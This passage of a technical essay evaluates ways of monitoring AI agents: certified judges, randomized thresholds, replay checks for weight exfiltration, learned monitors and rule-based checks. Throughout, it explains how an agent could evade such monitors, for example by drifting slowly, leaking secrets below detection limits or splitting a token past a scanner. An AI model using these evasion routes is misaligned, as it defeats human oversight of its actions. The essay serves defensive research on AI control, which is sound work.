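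Estimating the probabilities requires running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. Even if every copy gets the same answer, it takes 688 copies to establish that p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The smoothed classifiers gave correct answers with a certificate for 49% of the photographs at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognize. Without any attack, accuracy was 67% for the classifier tuned to radius 0.5 and 44% for the one tuned to radius 3.

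### Counting edits in text

Words are discrete, so certificates for text use kinds of randomness other than Gaussian noise. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly deletes tokens at random, classifies what remains each time, and takes the most common answer.

The guarantee is easy to derive when the method deletes every token with the same probability ψ. Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens, and apply the same random deletions to the original text and the altered one. With probability ψʳ, all r replaced tokens disappear and the two remainders are identical. The probability p of the top answer can therefore fall by at most 1 − ψʳ, and the answer can't change as long as

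p − (1 − ψʳ) > ½

With p = 0.99, deleting 90% of tokens certifies the answer against up to 6 token replacements, and deleting 99% certifies it against up to 66. Similar arguments cover insertions and deletions.

Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, because longer texts usually remain recognizable after heavier deletion. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate was up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. This improvement is smaller than it sounds, because for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, going from five replacements to ten multiplies the number of texts covered by about 10³⁰.

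Which changes a certificate covers also depends on the choice of distance. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language-model classifiers against a limited number of replaced tokens. Its distance compares two texts position by position, so inserting one word near the start doesn't count as a small change, because it moves all the later words.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes a certificate that takes much less computation. A convolutional network is trained so that its output can change only by a limited amount per edit, and one run then gives both the answer and the certificate. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, the network classified 38.80% of items correctly with a certificate for one edit, and 13.93% with a certificate for two. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always answered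 "sports" would be right on 25% of items, with a certificate for any number of edits.

Agent transcripts are much longer than news items, which allows heavier deletion. Certifying a verdict on a transcript of 21,800 tokens against 66 replacements would require a judge to give the same verdict on 99% of copies that each keep about 218 random tokens. But a harmful command of 20 tokens would be entirely missing from 82% of those copies, so the smoothed judge would probably clear the transcript. The certificate would then prove only that replacing up to 66 tokens could not change the wrong verdict.

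### Certificates that hold on average

Conformal methods need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. Their calibrated thresholds control false alarms if new inputs resemble the calibration set, but an input that an attacker has altered might not. Robust versions require that the input resembled the calibration set before the attacker altered it, and that the attacker changed it by no more than a known distance.

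*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses this idea to replace most of the computation in randomised smoothing. A test that needs little computation determines whether to accept the classifier's answer, and the guarantee limits how often the test accepts an answer that the attacker has changed.

The operator has to calibrate the detector to a lower error rate than it will accept under attack. Suppose it wants at most 5% false approvals, the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the attacker can shift an image by 0.14. The smoothing argument shows that an error rate of q on noisy, unaltered images can rise under attack to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 0.14/0.5). The operator therefore has to calibrate to q = 2.7% to stay below 5%. For a shift of 1, q would have to be about 0.013%, and calibration would take about 7,500 images even if it produced no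 errors.

On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 0.14 and a 5% limit on false approvals, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | Images certified | Model runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 | For each image |
| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 51 | On average |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 | On average |

Of the 51 runs, 50 choose the label and only one goes to the certificate.

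If certifying a verdict meant running a monitor like OpenAI's 2,000 times, and each run used 20% as much computing power as the agent, monitoring would use 400 times as much computing power as the agent. Deleting 99% of the tokens in each copy of the input might reduce this to four times, if the computing power needed is proportional to the input's length.

But an average guarantee is poorly suited to an adversary who chooses the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker choose the worst alteration of each image, but not the image itself. Their guarantee would still hold if all the errors fell on one kind of image. An agent writes its whole trajectory, so it could keep to the kind of trajectory on which the detector makes errors.

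### Harm doesn't stay near known examples

All of these certificates start from a known input and cover everything within some distance of it. Harmful trajectories are alike in the harm they do, but they may share very little text. For example, an agent could steal a customer database by uploading it, emailing it in pieces, publishing it in a code repository, or writing a program that sends it out slowly. A certificate around a transcript of the upload covers many rewordings of it but none of the other methods. The model that split an authentication token in two to get past OpenAI's scanner had likewise found a new method, which a certificate for small edits wouldn't have covered.

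Certificates can also cover transcripts that should get different verdicts. In the four-action example, the honest agent and the thief both upload files, and their commands may differ only in the address, which could be a single token. If so, a judge that clears the honest upload with a certificate for any one-token edit must also clear the theft. The operator could instead certify only the judge's alarms, so that every transcript near a known theft also triggers one, but then the honest upload causes a false alarm. Tramèr found a similar problem with a detector of altered digit images, whose claimed robustness covered changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

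A limit on edits does make sense when someone other than the agent tampers with part of the transcript, because an outsider might control only a file name or the subject line of an email that the agent reads. If the judge deletes 99% of tokens and still gives the same verdict on 99% of copies, the certificate covers up to 67 inserted tokens, which is enough for most subject lines. The certificate does not protect the judge from the agent itself.

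### Restricting what the agent can do

The best reply to this criticism is that permissions can make many harmful trajectories impossible, so the judge never has to catch them. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, no matter how it words the command.

An operator can check the judge exhaustively if the agent's permissions are tight enough. Suppose the agent has 12 fixed commands and the judge's only input is those commands. If it judges each command separately, 12 tests cover every case. If it judges sequences of five, there are 248,832 cases, which an operator could still test. Sequences of 20 give about 4 × 10²¹ cases, too many for anyone to test.

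It also helps to log the effects of commands instead of their text. Many programs that upload a file would then leave the same entry, such as "sent 2 GB to an address outside the company". Nearby records would be more likely to describe similar harm, so a certificate based on distance would be more useful.

I think this reply is right, but in the clearest cases the permissions provide the guarantee. If an operator can list every possible command and work out which are harmful, a fixed rule can block those without a judge. Similarly, a working limit of $500 per session caps an agent's spending even if the judge fails completely. But agents that write software usually need to run their own programs, and there are far too many possible programs to check. Permissions can rule out some of the worst outcomes for these agents, but the judge has to handle the rest, and there is no proof that it will.

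### Choosing the threshold at random

Control engineers have another kind of guarantee, which comes from randomizing the defence. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021), the operator draws the detector's threshold at random at the start of each period. The attacker knows the plant, the detector and the list of possible thresholds, but not which one is in use. An attacker who triggers an alarm gains nothing.

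The defender wants to minimize the total loss from false alarms and damage. The attacker must choose between a small attack that stays below every threshold and a larger one that might be caught. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is Bayesian because the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal and assigns a probability to each possible goal.

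Umsonst and colleagues simulated a plant with four water tanks, two sensors and a chi-squared detector. In their simulation, the most damage an attacker can do undetected is proportional to the detector's threshold. The table shows the defender's best strategy against one type of attacker. A damage of 1 is the most an attacker can do while staying below the lowest threshold shown.

| Average steps between false alarms | Threshold | Probability of use | Greatest damage below it | Chance that this attack escapes | Expected damage |
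|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 33.3% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 16.7% | 1.5 | 66.7% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 10% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 23.0 | 6.7% | 2.5 | 40% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 33.3% | 3 | 33.3% | 1 |

The probabilities give every attack the same expected damage, so the attacker can't expect to do more than 1 unit. A detector that always used the lowest threshold would give the same limit, but it would raise a false alarm every 100 steps, compared with about every 285 steps with random thresholds.

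If moving from the second-highest threshold to the highest reduces the loss from false alarms by more than the expected loss from attacks, the defender should always use the highest threshold instead of randomising.

The guarantee also covers only average damage. An attacker who gambles on the highest threshold does three units of damage a third of the time, which matters if three units is enough to burst a tank. The analysis assumes that each attack finishes before the next threshold is drawn. Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a detected attacker gains nothing mostly favours the defender, and that an attacker who watches the switching before striking might gain more. In the table's example, learning the probabilities wouldn't help the attacker, because every attack has the same expected damage, but learning the current threshold would.

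An operator could easily draw a judge's threshold at random for each session. But the probabilities in the table depend on the greatest damage possible below each threshold. The engineers calculated that damage from the dynamics model, and nobody can calculate it for a judge. A disastrous trajectory that scores 1 out of 10 will pass under any threshold the operator is likely to draw. The operator would also have to end the session at the first alarm, or the agent could find the threshold by trial and error.

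Drawing the judge at random from a pool might work better, because different judges may miss different harmful trajectories. If at least three judges in a pool of ten would flag each harmful trajectory, every attempt has at least a 30% chance of being caught. This is a weaker requirement than having one judge that catches everything, but it still has to hold for every harmful trajectory the agent could produce.

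## Can a model of normal agent behaviour bring the residual back?

Several research groups have tried to predict what should happen next if nothing is wrong, which a judge doesn't do. Most of them get some kind of residual. The guarantees they can derive from it depend on how much they know about the agent in advance, and the models learned from normal runs don't connect the residual to harm.

| What is modelled | What is predicted | Residual | What returns |
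|---|---|---|---|
| A server running a known language model | The exact token it should return | Whether the token differs, and by how wide a margin | A limit on false alarms, and a link to one kind of harm |
| An agent's healthy runs | Measurements of its next step | The scaled prediction error | A limit on false alarms, for one deployment |
| Conversations under attack | The chat model's internal state at the next turn | None (the alarm uses a trained risk score) | Earlier warnings, without a guarantee |
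| A group of agents' recent behaviour | More of the same | The distance from the recent average | Fewer false alarms when behaviour drifts |
| Written rules | That a total or a permission holds | The size of the violation | Limits on the harms that the rules cover |

### Replaying the model

In one sense, a language-model agent already has a dynamics model, because its weights determine the probability of every next token. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used for sampling can recompute the output.

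*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses this to detect a compromised server. The server holds a model's weights, and an attacker who controls it wants to smuggle them out. The server has to return answers, so the attacker hides the weights in those answers. Where two next words would both read naturally, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, and an accomplice who requests the answers can decode the bits.

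The defence replays each prompt on a trusted server. The sampling method adds a random offset to the model's score for each candidate token and picks the token with the highest total. A seed fixes the offsets, so the trusted server can work out which token the suspect server should have returned. Mismatches between the expected and returned tokens serve as the residual.

With exact arithmetic, a single mismatch would prove tampering. But graphics processors round slightly differently from run to run, which can swap two tokens whose totals are nearly tied. Across the four models tested, honest servers returned a different token 0.4% to 1.75% of the time, and 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. These mismatches were concentrated in near-ties and were very rare where the prescribed token was far ahead. The monitor therefore records, for each of seven margins, whether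 the answer contained a mismatch where the prescribed token led by at least that much.

No formula gives the honest rate of these events, so the operator estimates it from 125 answers and takes an upper confidence limit q for each event. From then on, each new answer multiplies the evidence for an event by

1 + λ (A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, and λ is a stake set from earlier answers. With q = 0.1 and the largest stake allowed, an event multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and its absence halves it. For an honest server the factor averages at most 1, so the evidence is an e-process. The monitor averages the seven products and raises an alarm at 200. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.5%, plus another 0.5% in case the calibration limits were too low.

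This guarantee holds only if the prompt mix, model, hardware and serving software are the same as during calibration, and if the server was honest then.

When the attacker couldn't see the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it raised none on honest streams. An earlier rule, which reacts to single suspicious tokens, missed this attack and raised alarms on every honest stream. An attacker that knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can hide its bits in the near-ties where honest mismatches also occur.

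| Model | Bits leaked per token | Streams with an alarm within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

Honest runs of the last two models produced more mismatches at wide margins, which made the attacker harder to detect. The 1,000 streams for each setting reuse the same 250 answers, so they are not independent tests.

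At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of average length. Leaking the weights of a model with 30 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about 16 trillion tokens. A thief could therefore leak a small secret without the monitor detecting it, but would have to leak faster or wait a very long time to get the whole model.

The small calibration set also leaves a gap for attackers who act rarely. Even if an event never occurs in 125 honest answers, the upper limit on its rate is about 5.6%. An attacker who hides bits in only one answer in 25 would probably keep every event below its limit. The theorem that limits false alarms would then also limit the chance of ever catching this attacker to 0.5%. Calibrating on ten times as many answers would lower the 5.6% limit to about 0.6%.

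Even so, this method is the closest of these to the water tank. A server that always returns the prescribed token can't hide bits in its choice of words, so the harm has to show up in the residual, as it does when an attacker tampers with the tank's pump commands.

But the test only establishes where the tokens came from. If an agent decides to delete a customer's database, the trusted server will replay the same decision and find no mismatch. The tank's attacker is outside the plant, so the equations can describe what the plant would do if left alone. When an agent itself misbehaves, a perfect model of that agent predicts the misbehaviour too. The useful comparison is with what a well-behaved agent would have done, but nobody has equations that predict this.

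### Learning from healthy runs

One substitute is to learn normal behaviour from runs in which nothing went wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) does this with a monitor built much like the tank's. The basic version turns each step of the agent's run into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarise the text, four measure how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and the rest describe the action, such as its type and whether it caused an error. A small recurrent network predicts the next step's numbers. Its internal connections are random and fixed, so fitting it requires only a linear regression on healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.

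The residual is the prediction error, divided by its usual size on healthy runs and squared. Separate CUSUMs accumulate it for the text, the uncertainty and the actions, and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three sums crosses a threshold. That threshold comes from other healthy runs, so, as with a judge, the false-alarm rate is under control as long as new healthy runs resemble the old ones.

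Dubey collected 2,823 runs with three agent frameworks, three local models and one commercial model, and found that a monitor fitted to one model can fail badly on another. A monitor fitted to Qwen2.5-7B and moved to Llama-3.1-8B, with matching tasks and tools, had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. The AUROC is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Refitting the monitor on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

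An engineer who replaces the tank's sensor can recalculate the threshold from the new noise variance, whereas the operator of a fitted monitor has to collect new healthy runs and refit it. On AFTraj-2K, a benchmark from another research group, the monitor's AUROC was a respectable 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures when false alarms were limited to 5%. Most of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset, which left the CUSUM little time to accumulate evidence.

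Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 labelled prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the information the agent received had been corrupted. The monitor caught every case of corruption on the same data. The judge and the monitor would probably work better together than alone.

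Most of these failures were faults that Dubey injected, and the detection rates don't come from agents trying to evade the monitor. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed, and the monitors did no better than chance at ranking these. Every monitor that relied on surprise at each step missed slow goal drift, even though the drift wasn't designed to avoid detection, so an agent trying to evade such a monitor could start by drifting slowly. The paper is a preprint by a single author, so its figures need independent confirmation.

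*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also trains a model on successful runs and uses the model's reconstruction error as the score, with a conformal threshold. It applies this score to runs already known to have failed to find the steps responsible, so the method doesn't have to distinguish failing runs from healthy ones.

### Simulating the next few turns

A predictive model can also help without a residual. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user gradually talks a chat model into giving a harmful answer. At each turn, the system condenses the chat model's internal activity into 69 numbers related to safety. A small network learns to predict the next turn's numbers from the user's message.

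A separate classifier turns the 69 numbers into a risk score, and a CUSUM accumulates the log-odds implied by the score. This sum, rather than the prediction error, triggers the alarm. When the sum is high but not conclusive, the predictive network simulates eight three-turn futures in which the user sends messages typical of an attack and eight in which the messages are harmless. If the two sets of futures end far apart, the system raises the alarm early.

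On three benchmarks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chat model complied, and 6.6% to 8% of harmless conversations triggered false alarms. On the main benchmark, removing the simulations cut the average lead from 1.11 turns to 0.53. Simulating only attacks raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 25.6%, because even a harmless conversation looks dangerous if one assumes the user is about to attack.

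The lead also depends on when the chat model is judged to have complied. Yan and colleagues count from the first answer that at least two of three classifiers label harmful. If one classifier is enough, the alarm on the main benchmark comes 1.53 turns too late on average, though the alarms from the systems they compared it with come even later.

Yan and colleagues cite the proof that a CUSUM has the shortest possible delay, but that proof doesn't cover a sum built from a trained classifier's scores. They acknowledge that unfamiliar kinds of attack may require retraining, and they tested the system on only one chat model.

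### A baseline that moves

If honest behaviour keeps changing, an operator might let the definition of normal change with it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this in a simulation of five agents that question one another and remember the answers. Some of the correct answers change over time, so the agents have to keep learning. At each step, a single statistic summarises how the group answers a set of questions. The monitor raises an alarm when this statistic is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its average.

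When the average came from early in the run, ordinary learning soon pushed the number outside its limits and caused false alarms. Recalculating the average and the limits from the latest 200 steps mostly prevented them.

Helm and colleagues then had one agent sabotage the others by answering them with a fixed phrase up to 75% of the time. The alarms were clear when the sabotage built up over 10 steps. Over 800 steps, the alarm limits shifted with the sabotage and the monitored number mostly stayed inside them, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

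Suppose the number is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and an attacker moves its mean by 0.002 standard deviations at each step. The current mean is then only about 0.2 standard deviations ahead of the average of the last 200 values. With limits three standard deviations from that average, the alarm rate rises from about 0.27% to 0.32% of steps, even though the mean moves by ten standard deviations over 5,000 steps. With a fixed baseline, the alarm rate would have reached 50% by step 1,500.

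Helm and colleagues prove more generally that enough saboteurs, acting slowly enough, can shift the system by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as the attacker likes. Their proof assumes that normal values are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, which they admit isn't true of their own simulation. A CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its baseline comes from the same moving window, because its increments return to normal once the window contains only shifted values.

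In larger simulations that replaced the language model with a simple program, 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents spread their phrase to 57% of the others. The monitor raised no more alarms than in matched runs without saboteurs, though alarms were rare in both.

They conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker. This seems plausible for a monitor that measures only how much behaviour has changed. A monitor that could check whether the change was correct might do better. In the main simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had answers that never changed, so checking those answers directly might have exposed the saboteur.

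### Surprise is not harm

A more basic problem is that some residuals measure only how unexpected an action is, which may not reflect how harmful it is. On the tank, an attack that keeps the residual small can do only a little damage at each step. But an agent that emails a report every Friday can send it to a competitor by changing one address, which may hardly affect the prediction error. An honest agent may cause a large error by using a tool for the first time. On ATBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

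One answer is to predict harm directly, as *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does. Experts describe an agent's situation with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and mark some combinations as unsafe. The system then learns a Markov chain from past runs. In the paper's example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, so the chain gives this move a probability of 17%. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe and intervenes if that probability is too low.

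In simulated household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while keeping 80% of the task completions. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lost more task completions. There is also a statistical analysis of how many runs the system needs to learn accurate probabilities. But these probabilities describe the agent that produced the runs, and they change if its behaviour does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce agents' safety, found that no other study it included expressed safety as a probability. Experts would also find it much harder to list the unsafe states of a software project than those of a kitchen.

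What counts as normal also depends on the task. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first looked for statistical outliers among trajectories, regardless of what the user had asked for, and reached an F1 score below 0.70. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Checking whether the trajectory matched the task raised the score to about 0.82, though the method still worked poorly across different trajectory formats. A judge also compares what an agent does with what the user asked for, so a better model of normal behaviour may end up resembling a judge.

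The calibration data can also include misbehaviour. A judge's threshold will then be too high, but the bad runs may still have the highest scores, and an operator who reads those runs can find them. A predictive model trained on the same runs learns to predict the misbehaviour, so the residual becomes too small to reveal it. For example, an agent that completes every task while copying the customer's data would supply a full set of runs that look healthy.

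A server's operator can start with a clean installation, but an agent that learned a bad habit in training may never have had a clean period. Learning normal behaviour from a different, trusted model would avoid this problem, but Dubey's monitor stopped working when applied to a different model.

### Rules in place of physical laws

Perhaps the best reply to these objections is to write down what must be true whatever the agent does, rather than try to predict its behaviour. Physical laws help protect a plant because an attacker can't break them. A rule that software enforces on every action can offer similar protection, and it can also supply a residual. If the results an agent received add up to $450 and it reports a total of $540, the residual is $90. An honest, correct run has a residual of exactly zero, so the operator doesn't need a null distribution, a threshold or a calibration set.

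Dubey tried checks of this kind on the same runs as the learned monitor. Recomputing the total caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Also checking that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught from 60% to 96%.

Dubey wrote these checks after inspecting the failures in those runs, so the fairer test is on 120 new runs with the checks unchanged. On these, they caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the second check, and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. They also caught all 110 failures by the Llama model without recalibration. With no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The tasks also suited the checks, because each had a definite total and a known list of required calls. If a tool returns a wrong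 but plausible number, the total computed from it will pass.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares a rule with judges on simulated airline and retail customer service. People labelled 120 of the 2,160 runs. In 11 of these, the agent had made a database change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that wasn't eligible. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11 runs, even when its prompt included the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy in its prompt. With the policy, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

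A rule that flagged any database change in a task that required none caught all 11. The comparison favours the rule, because the benchmark specifies which tasks require a change, and a real company would have to work that out for each request. Im also tested safeguards that checked the evidence before a change, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the runs that Im traced, the summary given to the safeguards left out the order's status and the customer's authentication, so they rejected valid requests.

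Some authorisation systems avoid this dependence on summaries by having the operator declare the relevant facts in advance. In *AGATE* (2026), the operator states outside the conversation which tools an agent may use, which files and credentials need protection and where data may go. Ordinary code checks each action against these declarations and keeps a ledger that connects repeated requests. No language model takes part in the decision, so an instruction planted on a web page can't grant a permission.

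Rules about totals require more than a check on each agent. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and act independently. If both see that $60,000 has been spent and each then spends $30,000, each purchase obeys the rule on its own, but the total comes to $120,000. To prevent this, one component has to see the whole account and approve the purchases in turn, whereas water is conserved without any such control.

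People also change permissions often, and they make mistakes. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a task that should be able to delete each of two items once, but whose combined permissions let it delete one of them twice. Its software counts uses and checks every tool call, and the paper proves that, under certain conditions, revising permissions doesn't break existing workflows. The proof doesn't show that the permissions were right in the first place.

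Written rules can restore a limit on harm wherever people can define and count the harm, provided the agent cannot bypass the software that enforces the rules. Unlike the tank's equation, which covers everything the water can do, permissions cover only the resources that somebody listed. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a subtle flaw without exceeding any budget or contacting any forbidden address.
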